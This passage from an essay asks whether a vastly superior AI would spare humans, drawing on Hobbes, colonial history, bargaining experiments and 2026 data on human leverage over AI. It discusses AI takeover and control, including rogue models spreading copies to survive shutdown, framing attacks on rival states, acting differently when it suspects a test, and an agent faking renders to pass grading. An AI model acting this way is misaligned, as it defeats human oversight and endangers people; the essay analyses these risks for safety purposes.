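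Bostrom also notes that prudential reasons of this kind can depend on uncertainty, which may disappear as an agent learns more. Matolcsi's plan therefore requires the AI to bind itself early, before it is clever enough to find out whether it is in a simulation. An AI that investigated first would forfeit the reward if it was being tested, but would learn that it had nothing to fear if it was not.

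*Karma Tests in Logical Counterfactual Simulations* tries to extend the uncertainty to an AI that seems to have ruled out every rival. The testers would simulate worlds in which logic appeared to work differently, so that an agent could be certain of its absolute power and still be wrong. But they would have to deceive a superintelligence about mathematics, and nobody knows whether that is possible.

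## Historical cases of very unequal power

In 416 BC Athens sent 38 ships and about 3,000 soldiers to Melos, a small neutral island, and told its leaders to join the Athenian empire or face destruction. The Greek historian Thucydides wrote up the negotiation as a dialogue, which Hobbes knew well because he translated Thucydides into English. In Hobbes's translation, published in 1629, the Athenians say that "justice is then only agreed on when the necessity is equal", and that otherwise the strong take what they can and the weak accept whatever terms they can get.

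The Melians appealed to Athenian interests, saying that Athens might one day fall and need mercy itself, and that attacking a neutral would turn other neutrals into enemies. The Athenians answered that they would take that risk, and that their subjects would see a free Melos as a sign of Athenian weakness. They added that both sides would gain if Melos surrendered, since the Melians would live and Athens would get the island undamaged.

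The Melians could have made a bargain with Athens, even though Athens was far stronger. They refused because they hoped for help from the gods and from Sparta, but no help came. After a siege they surrendered. The Athenians killed the men, enslaved the women and children, and sent 500 colonists to take over the land.

Melos is included because the speakers argue about Hobbes's premise, not because it was typical. Thucydides was in exile at the time, and he admitted that he composed speeches partly from what he thought the occasion required. Athens had also treated Mytilene, a rebel ally, differently eleven years earlier. The Athenian assembly voted to kill all the city's men, then reopened the question the next day because many Athenians thought the decision cruel. Diodotus, who spoke for mercy, said little about cruelty and argued instead that rebels who expect to die anyway will fight to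 the end, and that a ruined city pays no tribute. The assembly narrowly voted for mercy, though Athens still executed about a thousand men.

### Buying land and taking it

North America is a better test than Melos because the same two sides dealt with each other for a century while the balance of power shifted. Settlers also mostly wanted the Indian nations' land rather than their labour, so the case is closer to the worry about AI than most colonial history is.

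In *Raid or Trade?*, Anderson and McChesney (1994) asked why settlers sometimes bought Native American land and sometimes seized it. In their model, as described in The American Conservative's *Raiding and Trading in the American West*, the choice depends on the relative costs of fighting and negotiating. Better weapons lower the cost of fighting, and clear land rights lower the cost of negotiating because buyers know whom to pay.

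They tested this by comparing the number of treaties with the number of battles. Reason's *The War-Treaty Ratio* quotes a summary by the journalist John Tierney, in which treaties far outnumbered battles in every decade from 1790 to 1840. Battles outnumbered treaties over the next thirty years and soared after the army expanded during the Civil War. The Independent Institute's *The Not-So-Wild, Wild West* puts total payments for Indian land at about $800 million by the twentieth century.

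Anderson and McChesney put much of the blame on the standing army. Before it existed, settlers who wanted land usually had to fight for it themselves or rely on a local militia. Suppose a valley is worth 100 to them, its owners would sell for 40, and taking it by force would cost 60. The settlers will buy. If an army paid for by taxpayers elsewhere bears 50 of that cost, force costs the settlers only 10 and they will take the valley, although the total cost of fighting is still 60. The army also created officers whose careers benefited from war.

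The explanation is plausible, but the sources date the standing army to after the peaceful pattern ended. The International Center for Law & Economics' *Raid or Trade?* says that the pattern lasted only until about 1830, while Tierney dates the army to the Mexican War of the 1840s and The American Conservative dates it to the years after the Civil War. Other conditions were also changing. The settler population grew from under 3 million in 1780 to 38 million in 1870, and the frontier reached the Great Plains, where nations that followed the bison had less clearly defined claims to land.

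Counting battles is also difficult because, as Friedman (2014) points out, many small fights probably went unrecorded. Since the army kept many of the records, a bigger army may have meant better records as well as more fighting. *Indigenous Nations and the Development of the U.S. Economy* (Carlos, Feir and Redish, 2022) uses a list of 160 major battles, but also cites a study that found over 1,800 violent incidents in military records from 1830 to 1897.

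A more serious problem is that a treaty need not be a fair trade. Spirling (2014), in *US Treaties with American Indians a Product of Power Differential*, used a computer to compare the wording of about 600 treaties and similar agreements from 1784 to 1911 and ranked them by harshness. Spirling found that the terms began to worsen in the 1820s, as the United States grew stronger. That was fifty years before Congress ended formal treaty-making in 1871, which historians often treat as the turning point. For at least part of that time, treaties still outnumbered battles, so the American Indian nations' loss of power was visible in the terms they had to sign earlier than in the number of wars.

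According to the Independent Institute, the Santee Sioux sold 24 million acres to the U.S. government in 1851 for $1.41 million, or about 6 cents an acre, and the government then failed to pay as agreed. The government's minimum price for public land at the time was $1.25 an acre.

Carlos and colleagues found that even sparse settlement in a neighbouring county made a nation more likely to give up its land within the decade. They take this, together with Spirling's results, as evidence that the nations' bargaining power was falling, even as more settlers wanted their land. Greater demand for the land could have strengthened the nations' position only if they had been able to refuse to give it up.

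California is an extreme example. In 1851 more than a hundred Native nations signed 18 treaties, giving up about 66.5 million acres and keeping about 8.5 million. The Senate rejected the treaties and kept them secret, and the nations lost the land without compensation. One of California's senators explained that some of the reserved land contained minerals, and that the whole army could not have kept miners out. The treaty negotiators could not bind the Senate, which doubted it could restrain the miners. A single AI would not have this particular difficulty in keeping its word, although a large population of AIs might.

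### Credit from raiders

In nineteenth-century west central Africa, villages too weak to resist armed caravans still traded with them. Leeson (2007) chose this case in *Trading with Bandits* because trade seemed so unlikely there. The caravans, typically of 70 or 80 people, controlled the supply of guns to the interior. They could rob a village and leave for the coast, and the villagers could neither flee nor punish them.

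The villagers protected themselves by owning little worth stealing. They collected ivory, rubber and beeswax only after a caravan had paid for them in advance, mostly with cloth, alcohol and tobacco, which the villagers used up before the caravan returned. Thompson's model of an AI that pays for zinc in advance is based on this arrangement. The debt also gave the caravan a reason to keep the villagers alive and to protect them from other caravans. However, Leeson's evidence for such protection is weak. His main example is of traders who plundered rival caravans over a business grievance.

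Some villages could not make themselves poor enough to deter robbery, because they held their wealth in slaves and livestock. They demanded *tribute*, a payment for permission to trade. Suppose a caravan could steal goods worth 35, or trade on credit for goods worth 50 later. A patient caravan, with a discount factor of 0.9, values the trade at 45, which is 10 more than the theft, so the village can charge it up to 10. An impatient caravan, with a factor of 0.6, values the trade at only 30 and will rob the village. If each robbery costs the village 20 and four caravans in five are patient, a tribute of 5 from each patient caravan covers the loss. If only half are patient, the village would need 20 from each, which is more than the 10 they would pay.

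Leeson's evidence consists of reports by about 20 European travellers, most of them from the second half of the century. The reports repeatedly describe credit, and legal exports from Angola's remote interior reached nearly $4 million a year by the century's end. But the reports don't show what share of caravans robbed the villages they visited. Leeson also notes that sources from the first half of the century, when traders mainly wanted slaves, rarely mention credit. This fits his theory, because villagers could not protect themselves from enslavement by leaving goods uncollected in the forest, but the earlier records may also just be sparser.

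The arrangement had another weakness. Leaving rubber in the forest protected people from thieves, but not from anyone who could force them to collect it. This became obvious in the Congo Free State, to the north, where agents of its ruler, King Leopold II of Belgium, also wanted wild rubber. From the 1890s, they took village women hostage until the men brought in a quota.

Leeson's villagers were safe only to the extent that the caravans wanted something, such as rubber, that did not exist until the villagers had worked for it. An AI might want such goods, but it might equally want land, sunlight or minerals, which exist without human work.

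### When scarce labour frees people

The history of forced labour suggests that people whose work is scarce and valuable are not always treated well. After the Black Death killed perhaps a third or more of Europe's population, serfdom declined in England and much of western Europe. But landlords in parts of eastern Europe, where workers were also scarce, later bound their peasants more tightly.

Acemoglu and Wolitzky (2011), in *The Economics of Labor Coercion*, built a model in which a shortage of workers can either increase or reduce coercion. An employer can offer wages, or spend money on guns and guards to make a worker accept less. A shortage raises the price of what workers produce, so each worker is worth more to the employer and coercion becomes more profitable. But it may also improve a worker's *outside option*, what she could get elsewhere, which makes coercion less attractive.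 In the model, scarcity leads to more coercion if and only if its direct effect raises the price of output by more than it raises outside options.

If a plague raised the value of a peasant's harvest by 6 and what she could earn by running away to a town by only 2, her lord would hire more guards. If the figures were reversed, he would use less force. An earlier version of the paper includes a third effect, which is that employers who must buy guns before they know whether they will find workers have less reason to buy them when workers are scarce.

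Acemoglu and Wolitzky also concluded that a market in slaves makes those already enslaved worse off, and that coercion works better in jobs where workers do not have to make investments specific to one employer, such as learning skills useful only to him.

This theory can explain why serfdom declined in one place and grew in another, but explaining both outcomes is a weak test unless someone measures the two effects separately. *Contagious Coercion* (2023), a study of serfdom in the Baltics after outbreaks of plague, cites no earlier causal test of how labour scarcity affects forced labour.

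The model's main lesson for AI is that people can be needed without being free. An AI that needed human work and could stop people from leaving might treat them as the eastern landlords did. Capable machines would make labour abundant, and an AI with enough of them would have no reason to force anyone to work. But people whose work nobody needs also have poor outside options.

### The horse

American horses are the clearest case of a population that lost its economic use. According to agricultural statistics, US farms had about 26 million horses and mules in 1915, about 7.6 million in 1950 and 3 million in 1960, a fall of almost nine tenths in 45 years. Over roughly the same period, the number of tractors on farms rose from fewer than 250,000 in 1920 to more than 4 million.

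Horses were expensive to keep. At their peak they ate the crops from more than a fifth of the country's harvested cropland, and each tractor that replaced a team freed land for other uses. Farmers could reduce the number of horses without hating or killing them, by no longer breeding them. Many did so, though they also sold a great many for slaughter.

The American Society for the Prevention of Cruelty to Animals, founded in 1866, began largely by protecting working horses in New York from mistreatment. Such campaigns limited how cruelly owners could treat their horses but did not require owners to keep them. The horse population later partly recovered, and an industry estimate for 2017 put it at about 7 million, but this includes horses that the old farm counts left out.

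The horse is no test of Ricardo's theorem, but it does show what can happen to dependants once their owners find something cheaper.

### What the cases have in common

| Case | Could the weak do serious harm? | Did the strong need their labour? | Did some of the strong object? | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Melos | Hardly | Little | Thucydides records nobody | Massacre and slavery |
| Indian nations before the 1820s | Yes | Some, in the fur trade | Yes | Mostly purchase of land |
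| Indian nations later in the century | Less and less | Little | Yes | Harsher treaties, war and reservations |
| West central African villages | Seldom | Yes | Little sign of it | Credit and tribute, with some plunder |
| Serfs and slaves | Sometimes, by revolt | Yes | Often | Forced labour, sometimes for centuries |
| American horses | No | Yes, then hardly at all | Yes, to cruelty | Numbers fell by almost nine tenths |

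Threat capacity made the most visible difference in North America. In 1792 Thomas Jefferson, then Secretary of State, thought an Indian war too serious to risk over a few intruding settlers. Encyclopedia of the Great Plains describes the early treaties as a practical alternative for colonial powers that could not defeat the Indian nations. It adds that the population balance shifted against those nations after 1812, and that negotiators often obtained their consent to later treaties by fraud and duress. The fur trade, which had made friendly relations profitable, also mattered less as the century went on, so it is hard to say how much of the change came from the nations' lost threat capacity and how much from their lost usefulness.

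The need for labour usually kept weaker people alive, but it also gave the strong a reason to control them. It did little for workers' freedom unless they could also leave, or hold back their effort without punishment.

Moral objections were common and often failed. Opponents denounced the Indian Removal Act of 1830 as a breach of treaties, but it narrowly passed the House of Representatives and led to the expulsion of the Cherokee and other nations from the south-east. Helen Hunt Jackson's *A Century of Dishonor* (1881) documented the government's broken promises when most of the land had already gone. But Britain abolished its slave trade in 1807 while the trade was still profitable, then spent decades using its navy against other countries' slave ships. Slaves had some power of their own, as the revolution in Haiti had just shown, but the British campaign is hard to explain without the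 many people who thought slavery was wrong.

Of the three, that one applies least to superhuman agents. A Hobbesian reasoner that does not care about people has no conscience for a campaigner to appeal to, and a single AI has no fellow citizens who might outvote it.

### Why an AI might be different

All the strong parties in these cases were human, so they could be killed and had reason to take that into account. The Melians had warned Athens that it might fall, and eleven years later Athens lost its fleet to Sparta. The historian Xenophon reports that the Athenians then expected to suffer what they had done to Melos. Sparta spared them, but their fear was reasonable. An AI that had made itself safe from everyone would not need to fear such retribution.

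The strong also depended on others. Hernán Cortés had a few hundred Spaniards and could not have conquered the Aztec Empire without the many thousands of the Aztecs' local enemies who fought beside him. Athens needed rowers and tribute, and the US Army needed recruits and taxes. Disease also did much to weaken the conquerors' opponents. Friedman notes that it caused most of the population loss among American Indians, so the outcome does not clearly show what superior weapons and organisation could do by themselves.

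These differences may make history too hopeful a guide to AI, but others may make it too grim. Conquerors wanted glory, revenge and promotion, and many despised the people they conquered. An indifferent AI would have none of these motives. Settlers were also tempted into wasteful wars because somebody else was paying. An AI would have to use its own resources, so it would not have that temptation.

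The choice of cases is also biased, because historians write about conquests far more than about weak peoples whom nobody bothered to conquer. The inhabitants of North Sentinel Island, in the Indian Ocean, have bows and arrows and trade with no one. India could overrun the island in a day, but Indian law forbids outsiders to approach it. The islanders are safe partly because many Indians think they should be left alone, and partly because India has no great need of a small forested island. A superintelligence might not have either of these reasons to spare Earth.

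## Experiments on how the strong treat the weak

In a laboratory, researchers can give one person control of some money and vary only what a weaker person can do about it. Hobbesian reasoners would share only as much as the weaker person's power makes worthwhile. Researchers can't run a comparable test to find out whether conscience or self-interest does more to protect the Sentinelese.

### The power to refuse

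In the *ultimatum game*, a proposer suggests how to divide a sum of money with a receiver. If the receiver accepts, they divide it that way, but if she refuses, neither gets anything. Refusing is a small act of sabotage, because she gives up her own share to destroy the proposer's.

Güth and Kocher (2013) report in *More than Thirty Years of Ultimatum Bargaining Experiments* that proposers in the ultimatum game usually offer 40–50% of the money, and receivers seldom accept less than 20%. A receiver who cared only about money would accept one cent, and a proposer who expected this would offer one cent. Chimpanzees come closer to playing this way than people do.

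However, a selfish proposer may also make a generous offer. Suppose 95% of receivers would accept $4 out of $10, but only 30% would accept $2. Offering $4 earns the proposer $5.70 on average, and offering $2 earns $2.40. Güth and Kocher note that offers of 40% or 50% earn the most, given how often real people refuse. A Hobbesian reasoner who knew this would therefore make much the same offers as a fair-minded person.

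The *dictator game* separates prudence from fairness by removing the receiver's power to refuse. The dictator divides the money and the receiver gets whatever the dictator leaves, so a Hobbesian reasoner in the dictator's role would keep everything.

Forsythe, Horowitz and colleagues (1994), in *Fairness in simple bargaining experiments*, paid people to play the ultimatum and dictator games and found significantly different results, so fairness alone could not explain the ultimatum offers. Bolton, Katok and Zwick (1998), in *Dictator game giving*, report that in the $10 dictator game, 79% of dictators gave something, 20% gave half, and the most common gift was $3.

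Dana et al. (2006) report that gifts average 20–30% across several dictator experiments. If dictators give about 25% and ultimatum offers, which receivers can refuse, average about 45%, then receivers get roughly 20 cents of each dollar because they can refuse and would get the other 25 anyway. Most people are therefore not pure Hobbesian reasoners, but they treat the weak noticeably better when the weak can hurt them.

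A dictator may also give because someone is watching. In an experiment that Bolton and colleagues describe, Elizabeth Hoffman and her co-workers gave dictators envelopes of dollar bills and blank slips of paper, so that not even the researchers could tell who had given what. Two thirds gave nothing, and fewer than 6% gave half. Dictators who had won their role in a quiz were also less generous. Bolton and colleagues found no effect of secrecy in their own experiment, and suspect that the results vary because the written instructions differed. If they are right, people can be generous to the powerless without an audience, but the wording of the instructions can affect how much they give.

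Hiding the offer weakens the receiver too. In another version of the ultimatum game, the receiver must accept or refuse without knowing the offer, so she cannot punish only the proposers who offer little. Güth and Kocher report that offers in this version were lower than in the usual ultimatum game but higher than in the dictator game. An AI that could conceal what it was taking would weaken human threats in the same way.

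### A little power and none at all

Researchers can also weaken a refusal so that it shrinks both shares instead of destroying them, as in one family of games in Güth and Kocher's survey. After a refusal, the players keep a fraction *k* of the proposed shares. If *k* is 0, this is the ordinary ultimatum game, and if *k* is 1, refusing has no effect.

A proposer with $10 who offers nothing gets at least 10*k*, even if the receiver refuses. If he offers *y*, he gets at most 10 − *y*. So a Hobbesian reasoner would never offer more than

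10(1 − *k*).

That limit is $5 when *k* is 0.5, $1 when *k* is 0.9, and nothing when *k* is 1.

In *Less power or powerless?* (2008), Handgraaf and colleagues used a modified ultimatum game to shift power towards the proposer. Offers fell as the receiver grew weaker, but rose again when the receiver was powerless. The researchers concluded that proposers saw the situation differently when the receiver had no power, and felt socially responsible. *Developing a sentence level fairness metric using word embeddings* summarises a similar finding by Van Dijk and Vermunt, that dictators felt a stronger duty to share fairly than players in an ultimatum game did.

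The receivers in Handgraaf's experiments did not expect this kindness. They preferred more power to less and thought they would do better with it, especially when the alternative was no power.

The treatment of the powerless resembles the humanity that Hume thought people owed to creatures who could never resist, but other experiments suggest that such humanity is less dependable. In the *impunity game*, the receiver can refuse her own share, but the strong player keeps his either way. Bolton and Zwick gave ten strong players a choice between dividing $4 equally and keeping a larger share, which ranged from $2.20 to $3.80. In the last five rounds, all 50 games ended with the strong player taking the larger share and the receiver accepting the rest. When a refusal would have destroyed both shares, only 30% of games ended that way.

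Bolton and colleagues later found that people decide how much to give based on the total money in a session, rather than game by game. They think this explains why the impunity players, who played ten times, seemed so much meaner than dictators who played once. Alternatively, even a useless power to refuse may keep the strong player thinking about a bargain instead of a responsibility.

In *Power and Fairness in a Generalized Ultimatum Game*, Ciampaglia, Lozano and Helbing (2014) found that bargaining power changed offers and acceptance rates but not how much money people donated. Power seems to have altered the players' tactics more than their concern for others.

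The powerless do worst when the strong have someone else to bargain with. Güth and van Damme had a proposer divide money among himself, a responder who could veto the division, and a third person who could do nothing. Neither the proposer nor the responder seemed to care much about the third person, although a later experiment with newspaper readers found some concern for that person. Humans would be in the third person's position if several AIs divided the world's resources among themselves.

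How the strong gained their power also affects how they treat the weak. *In-Organization Ethics Power-Allocation Mechanisms and Members’ Decision-Making Behavior* found that people who had gained power dishonestly gave less to powerless receivers, but made larger offers when the receivers could refuse. They behaved more like Hobbesian reasoners than honest players did. This is discouraging if an AI that gains control over people is most likely to have done so by deceiving them.

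If an AI had something like the human sense of responsibility, people might do better with no power over it than with a little. That possibility is a poor reason for people to give up whatever power they have, because an AI that reasoned as a Hobbesian would feel no such responsibility and would offer the powerless nothing.

### Victims who destroy their own income

The *power-to-take game* is closer to robbery than the ultimatum game, in which the money belongs to nobody until the players agree. Both players first earn money by working at a task. One of them, the taker, then announces what percentage of the other's earnings he will take. Before he collects, the victim can destroy any part of her earnings, and he gets his percentage of what is left.

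Suppose the victim has earned $10 and the taker claims 80%. If she destroys all of it, she loses the $2 she would have kept and he loses $8. If he claims only 50%, destroying it costs each of them $5. So the more he claims, the less revenge costs her, and if he claims everything, it costs her nothing.

A Hobbesian victim would destroy nothing as long as she could keep a cent, so a Hobbesian taker would take nearly everything from her. Against real people, he would have to allow for anger. Suppose each victim has $10, and one in ten would destroy it all if he claimed 50%, but one in two would if he claimed 80%. He would then earn $4.50 on average by claiming 50% and only $4 by claiming 80%.

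Bosman and van Winden (2002), in *Emotional Hazard in a Power-to-take Experiment*, found that higher claims made victims feel worse and that these feelings led them to destroy income. Their working paper, *The behavioral impact of emotions in a power to take game*, attributes the destruction to irritation and contempt, and reports that victims destroyed either nothing or everything.

Some people destroy their own property to spite a robber, which makes a scorched-earth threat to burn factories more believable. In the deterrence calculation, anger raises *p*, the chance that victims retaliate.

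However, anger does not increase the damage the weak can do. The game's rules guarantee the victim a chance to destroy her money before the taker can touch it, whereas an AI might seize the factories first. People also seem less willing to protest when protest is useless. According to *Characterizing Ultimatum Game responders*, receivers are least likely to refuse unfair offers in the impunity game, where a refusal hurts only themselves.

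In *Fairness Perceptions and Prosocial Emotions in the Power to Take*, Reuben and van Winden found that human takers who claimed an amount they themselves considered unfair felt more shame and guilt, emotions that would not trouble a Hobbesian reasoner.

### Language models as dictators

Some earlier machines were designed to be Hobbesian reasoners. For *Escaping the State of Nature* (2019), William Long built AI agents that learned by trial and error to maximise their own rewards, and put them together in the Civilization Game, a simulated state of nature. They learned to cooperate after he let them take account of how the others were learning and vote by majority to set up a Sovereign that changed the rewards. This supports Hobbes's remedy for roughly equal agents, but the study did not test how a much stronger agent treats a weak one.

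Language models learn from human writing, and developers then train them to give answers people approve of. The models might therefore share money even when sharing earns them nothing.

Einwiller, Ghosh Dastidar and colleagues (2025), in *Benevolent Dictators?*, asked eight models to divide sums such as $10 with a powerless participant. The models were mostly small or old, including GPT-4.1 mini, Claude 3 Haiku and Gemini 2.0 Flash. The researchers worded the request in ten ways and repeated each ten times, for up to 100 answers per model in each setting. Most models usually chose an even split, while humans give away about 28% on average. The Grok, Gemini and Llama models often gave away more than half. Only the Qwen model was much inclined to keep more for itself.

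On these results, the models are less Hobbesian than people, but some of their answers were unstable. Adding the standing instructions from DeepSeek's own chatbot made several models more generous. Gemini gave away far more when the researchers wrote "BTC" than when they wrote "Bitcoin", though the abbreviation should hardly matter to an agent that wanted the money.

It is also unclear what a model gives up by sharing. In one prompt from *Understanding the Mechanism of Altruism in Large Language Models* (2026), a model must divide $100 and print only a whole number. The model cannot spend the dollars it keeps, so it loses nothing by being generous. Einwiller and colleagues suggest a lack of self-interest or goals as one possible explanation of the even splits. Imaginary money is also a problem in experiments on people, since Forsythe and colleagues could not replicate their ultimatum results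 when they did not pay the players. A better test would let a model take something it needed for a task, such as computing time, from someone who could not object.

The even splits may also reflect what people expect of machines. *Do people expect different behavior from large language models* (2026) describes two experiments with 2,658 participants. In the dictator game, participants judged every split favouring the dictator less appropriate when a language model made it on someone's behalf than when a human did. Developers who train models on human approval may therefore be teaching them to share more evenly than people do.

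### The last round

In *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation*, Affonso (2026) had 25 models from seven developers play 38 games, in 51,906 trials. Anthropic's models offered 40–50% of the total in the ultimatum game, and OpenAI's newest models offered less. As with people, such offers could come from fairness or prudence. Repeated games reveal more about motives, because a player who knows that a round is the last knows that nobody can punish him afterwards.

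The ten-round games, which include several prisoner's dilemmas, distinguish the two better. A Hobbesian reasoner may cooperate early to keep the other player cooperating, but it will defect in the final round. Humans cooperate in about 10–20% of final rounds, while the models' cooperation rates varied far more.

| Model | Cooperation in round 1 | Round 9 | Round 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 100% | 56% | 57% |
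| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 100% | 61% | 32% |
| GPT-4.1 | 90% | 47% | 1.5% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 87% | 54% | 0% |
| GPT-5 Nano | 2% | 1% | 0.5% |

Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-4.1 played much as a Hobbesian reasoner would. GPT-5 Nano was more like Hobbes's Foole, because it defected even when cooperation would have earned it more points. In Affonso's standard prisoner's dilemma, each player gets 3 points if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the other gets nothing. Constant defection earns 14 points over ten rounds against an opponent that cooperates first and then copies the other player's previous move, while cooperating until the last round and then defecting earns 32.

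Claude Opus 4.6 often cooperated even when it had nothing more to gain by it. Affonso suggests that it may value cooperation for its own sake, but grants that it may just not be inclined to reason backwards from the last round. Either way, it gave up little, since cooperating in all ten rounds against the copying opponent earns 30 points, only 2 fewer than the best possible score. An AI that could take over the world would give up far more by holding back.

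This model cooperated 93% of the time after the other player had cooperated, but less than 5% of the time after a defection. People who had nothing to offer an AI could not rely on this kind of reciprocity. The figures for the larger models are rough, because Affonso tested them only against simple programs and only once for each combination of game and opponent.

It is hard to say whether fair play would last in stronger systems, because cooperation rates have already changed a great deal between versions. Among OpenAI's small models, the overall rate fell from 50% for GPT-4o Mini to 1.5% for GPT-5 Nano. Among Google's Flash models, it rose from 8% for Gemini 2.0 to 57% for Gemini 3. More capable models are not always more selfish, since Anthropic's larger models cooperated about 70% of the time and its smaller ones about 40%. Affonso found that the developer mattered more than size, reasoning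 ability or generation, which suggests that training strongly influences cooperation.

But developers could retrain or replace all these models. None could make itself safe from people, so the experiments cannot show how well training would restrain an AI that could. Ordinary good behaviour would be weak evidence, because in round nine Gemini 3 Pro cooperated almost as often as Claude Opus 4.6. Researchers could try the last-round test on a stronger system, but it would work only if the system believed that nobody could respond afterwards, since even a Hobbesian reasoner would have a reason to cooperate if it suspected a test.

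## What humans can still withhold from AI systems in 2026

Premise 3 is that humans could not threaten or sabotage a vastly superior AI and would have nothing of value to trade with it. At the end of 2026, none of this is true of existing AI systems, though humans are quickly losing their advantage in some kinds of work.

### The power to switch AI off

People own the computers that AI runs on, and developers regularly retire old models. In Hobbes's account, the weakest man needed a plot or allies to kill the strongest, but a company that runs a model only on its own computers can simply stop running it.

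This power is much weaker against a system that has spread. A developer cannot take back a model's weights once other people have downloaded them, and an AI with copies around the world could survive the loss of any one data centre. *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (Vermeer, 2025), a paper for the research organisation RAND, examined three responses to such a rogue AI: a high-altitude electromagnetic pulse, a worldwide internet shutdown, and specialised AI tools to use against it. In principle, one country could attempt any of these alone and at short notice. According to Deep News' *No "Ultimate Weapon" Against AI?* (2025), the study found none of them reliable. All were very hard to carry out and could do catastrophic damage to everyone else.

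The damage from taking down the internet also makes the threat less believable. Hospitals, banks and power companies rely on the internet, so an AI could reasonably doubt that a government would wreck so much of its own economy on a suspicion. But Vermeer's study considered only a few options, all for a late stage, so it does not show that people would be helpless. A company that noticed the problem while the AI was still confined to the company's computers could stop it with far less damage.

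People would also have to agree on what was happening. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux et al., 2025) describes an exercise that RAND ran four times, in which participants played senior American security officials during a worldwide cyberattack by AI agents. Participants favoured incompatible responses depending on whether they blamed China, terrorists or a rogue AI. Many thought current capabilities were inadequate, and that an effective response to a rogue AI might be nearly impossible because it had already spread so far.

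The exercise's designers decided how far the AI had spread, so the exercise is not evidence that a real system could spread that far. It is better evidence about confederacy, since an AI that could make its attack look like China's might turn its possible opponents against one another.

### Electricity, chips and consent

AI also depends on people for physical supplies such as electricity, because people run the power stations and repair the lines. The International Energy Agency estimated in *Energy and AI* (2025) that the world's data centres used about 415 terawatt-hours of electricity in 2024, or 1.5% of all electricity consumption. That is roughly the output of 47 large nuclear reactors running all year, though only part of it went to AI.

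Cutting off electricity would stop a data centre as soon as its batteries and generators ran out. Cutting off new chips would work much more slowly. If a tenth of an AI's remaining chips failed each year and it could not replace them, about half would still be working after six and a half years. A superintelligence might use that time to learn to make its own chips.

The Dutch company ASML is the only supplier of the machines that print the finest patterns on advanced chips, and one Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes most of those chips. People can easily interrupt a supply this concentrated. The concentration also means that an AI would have only a few places to seize, though it would have to learn a lot to run them.

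Data centres also need land and permission. On November 3, 2026, American voters decided 41 local ballot measures on data centres, and the side favouring limits won 40, according to *Voters favored limiting data center development* (Bonatesta, 2026). Voters approved five full bans, twelve partial bans and three six-month moratoriums. In Grove City, Ohio, they gave themselves a vote on any development that exceeds a set limit for land, water or electricity (20 megawatts). Nine of the 40 results were non-binding expressions of opinion.

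Mahoney (2026), in *Revolting Against Data Centers, Voters in Nearly 40 Towns Reject Projects*, attributes the results to anger about utility costs and pollution. The voters were not trying to keep leverage over a superintelligence, but people who can refuse a data centre because of their electricity bills can also refuse one for other reasons. Opposition extends beyond the towns that voted. Trapnell (2026), in *Map shows how data center measures fared across 10 states*, cites an October poll in which 71% of Ohioans favoured a temporary ban on new data centre construction.

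Local refusal has limits. Ohio already has more than 200 data centres operating, and a ban on new ones does not shut those down. A developer turned away by one town can also try another. Opponents of data centres lost only in Harwood, North Dakota, where voters rejected an extra review of industrial projects. An AI or its owner would need consent only from enough towns to host its data centres, not from humanity as a whole.

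Political Wire's *Voters Rebuff Data Centers in Nearly Every Ballot Measure* (2026) quotes CNBC as saying that the votes would further complicate the industry's expansion plans. But developers have a great deal of money to spend on finding sites. By late October, Bloomberg had counted more than $3 trillion in future spending commitments by Alphabet, Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle, according to The Next Web's *Big Tech has now committed more than $3 trillion to the AI build-out* (2026). The total covers data centres, equipment and energy, as well as some unrelated items.

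This spending is evidence of how much AI still needs from builders, chip makers and power companies. It also gives them a reason to keep supplying it. Some of the commitments are leases of up to 30 years, and a landlord who expects rent for that long will not want the building shut down.

### What withholding costs people

When OpenAI removed its GPT-4o model from ChatGPT in August 2025, so many users objected that the company restored it for paying customers within days. It retired the model again in February 2026. The users' attachment had only delayed the retirement, and that delay required no planning by GPT-4o.

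Businesses can become dependent in a more serious way. Suppose a hospital's staff-scheduling AI starts to misbehave, and the hospital expects to lose 20 if it leaves the AI running. In the first year, going back to the old method would cost only 5, so the hospital would switch the AI off. Ten years later, when nobody remembers the old method, going back might cost 50, so the hospital would tolerate the misbehaviour. The calculation is the same as in Thompson's model of theft, but here the AI's position improves even if the AI becomes no more capable.

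AI companies themselves may find it hardest to stop using AI. *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), by METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, examined how much AI speeds up the company's research. According to Mowshowitz's summary in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), capabilities are advancing about twice as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. AI's contribution to the research probably accounts for most of the increase. METR disclosed that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, so outsiders cannot check the estimate properly.

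If AI does speed up research, a company that stopped using it for research would lose much of that extra speed while its competitors kept theirs. AI companies are in much the same position as people in Hobbes's state of nature, except that the companies have governments above them that could make them all stop.

### Work on a computer

Trading value is harder to measure than electricity. The best evidence for computer work comes from *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025), which tests AI agents on 240 real freelance projects, such as animations, building designs and data analyses. An agent gets the client's instructions and files, and human evaluators compare its work with a paid professional's. The agent's automation rate is the percentage of projects in which a reasonable client would accept its work as at least as good as the professional's.

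| Date | Best agent | Automation rate |
|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Manus | 2.5% |
| July 2026 | Claude Fable 5 | 16.1% |
| November 2026 | Claude Fable 5.2 | 41.3% |

The July figure comes from 新智元's *AI打工大排行* (2026), a Chinese news report, and the November figure from Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026). American export controls interrupted the July test after 218 projects, but Fable 5 would still have scored 14.6% if it had failed all the remaining projects.

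At the median, the projects took professionals 11.5 hours and cost $200. The value of human work in trade depends on its price as well as its quality. The July testers let Fable 5 spend up to $150 on a project, so even where it matched a professional, it was not necessarily much cheaper. Humans will lose this ability to compete on price if computing power gets cheaper.

Mazeika and colleagues left out physical work, projects that require dealing with other people, and work whose results take time to appear. They also gave the agents complete instructions, although deciding what to ask for is often a large part of a job. The projects are also things that human clients want, and an AI that cared only about theorems would have no use for an animated advertisement, even if humans made better ones than it could.

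People were still better judges than AI in July. 新智元 reports that when the index's developers tried using AI to grade the work, the AI overestimated GPT-5.5's score by a factor of nearly three. In one 3D-modelling project, GPT-5.5 submitted fake pictures of its 3D model, and a grader could discover this only by opening the model.

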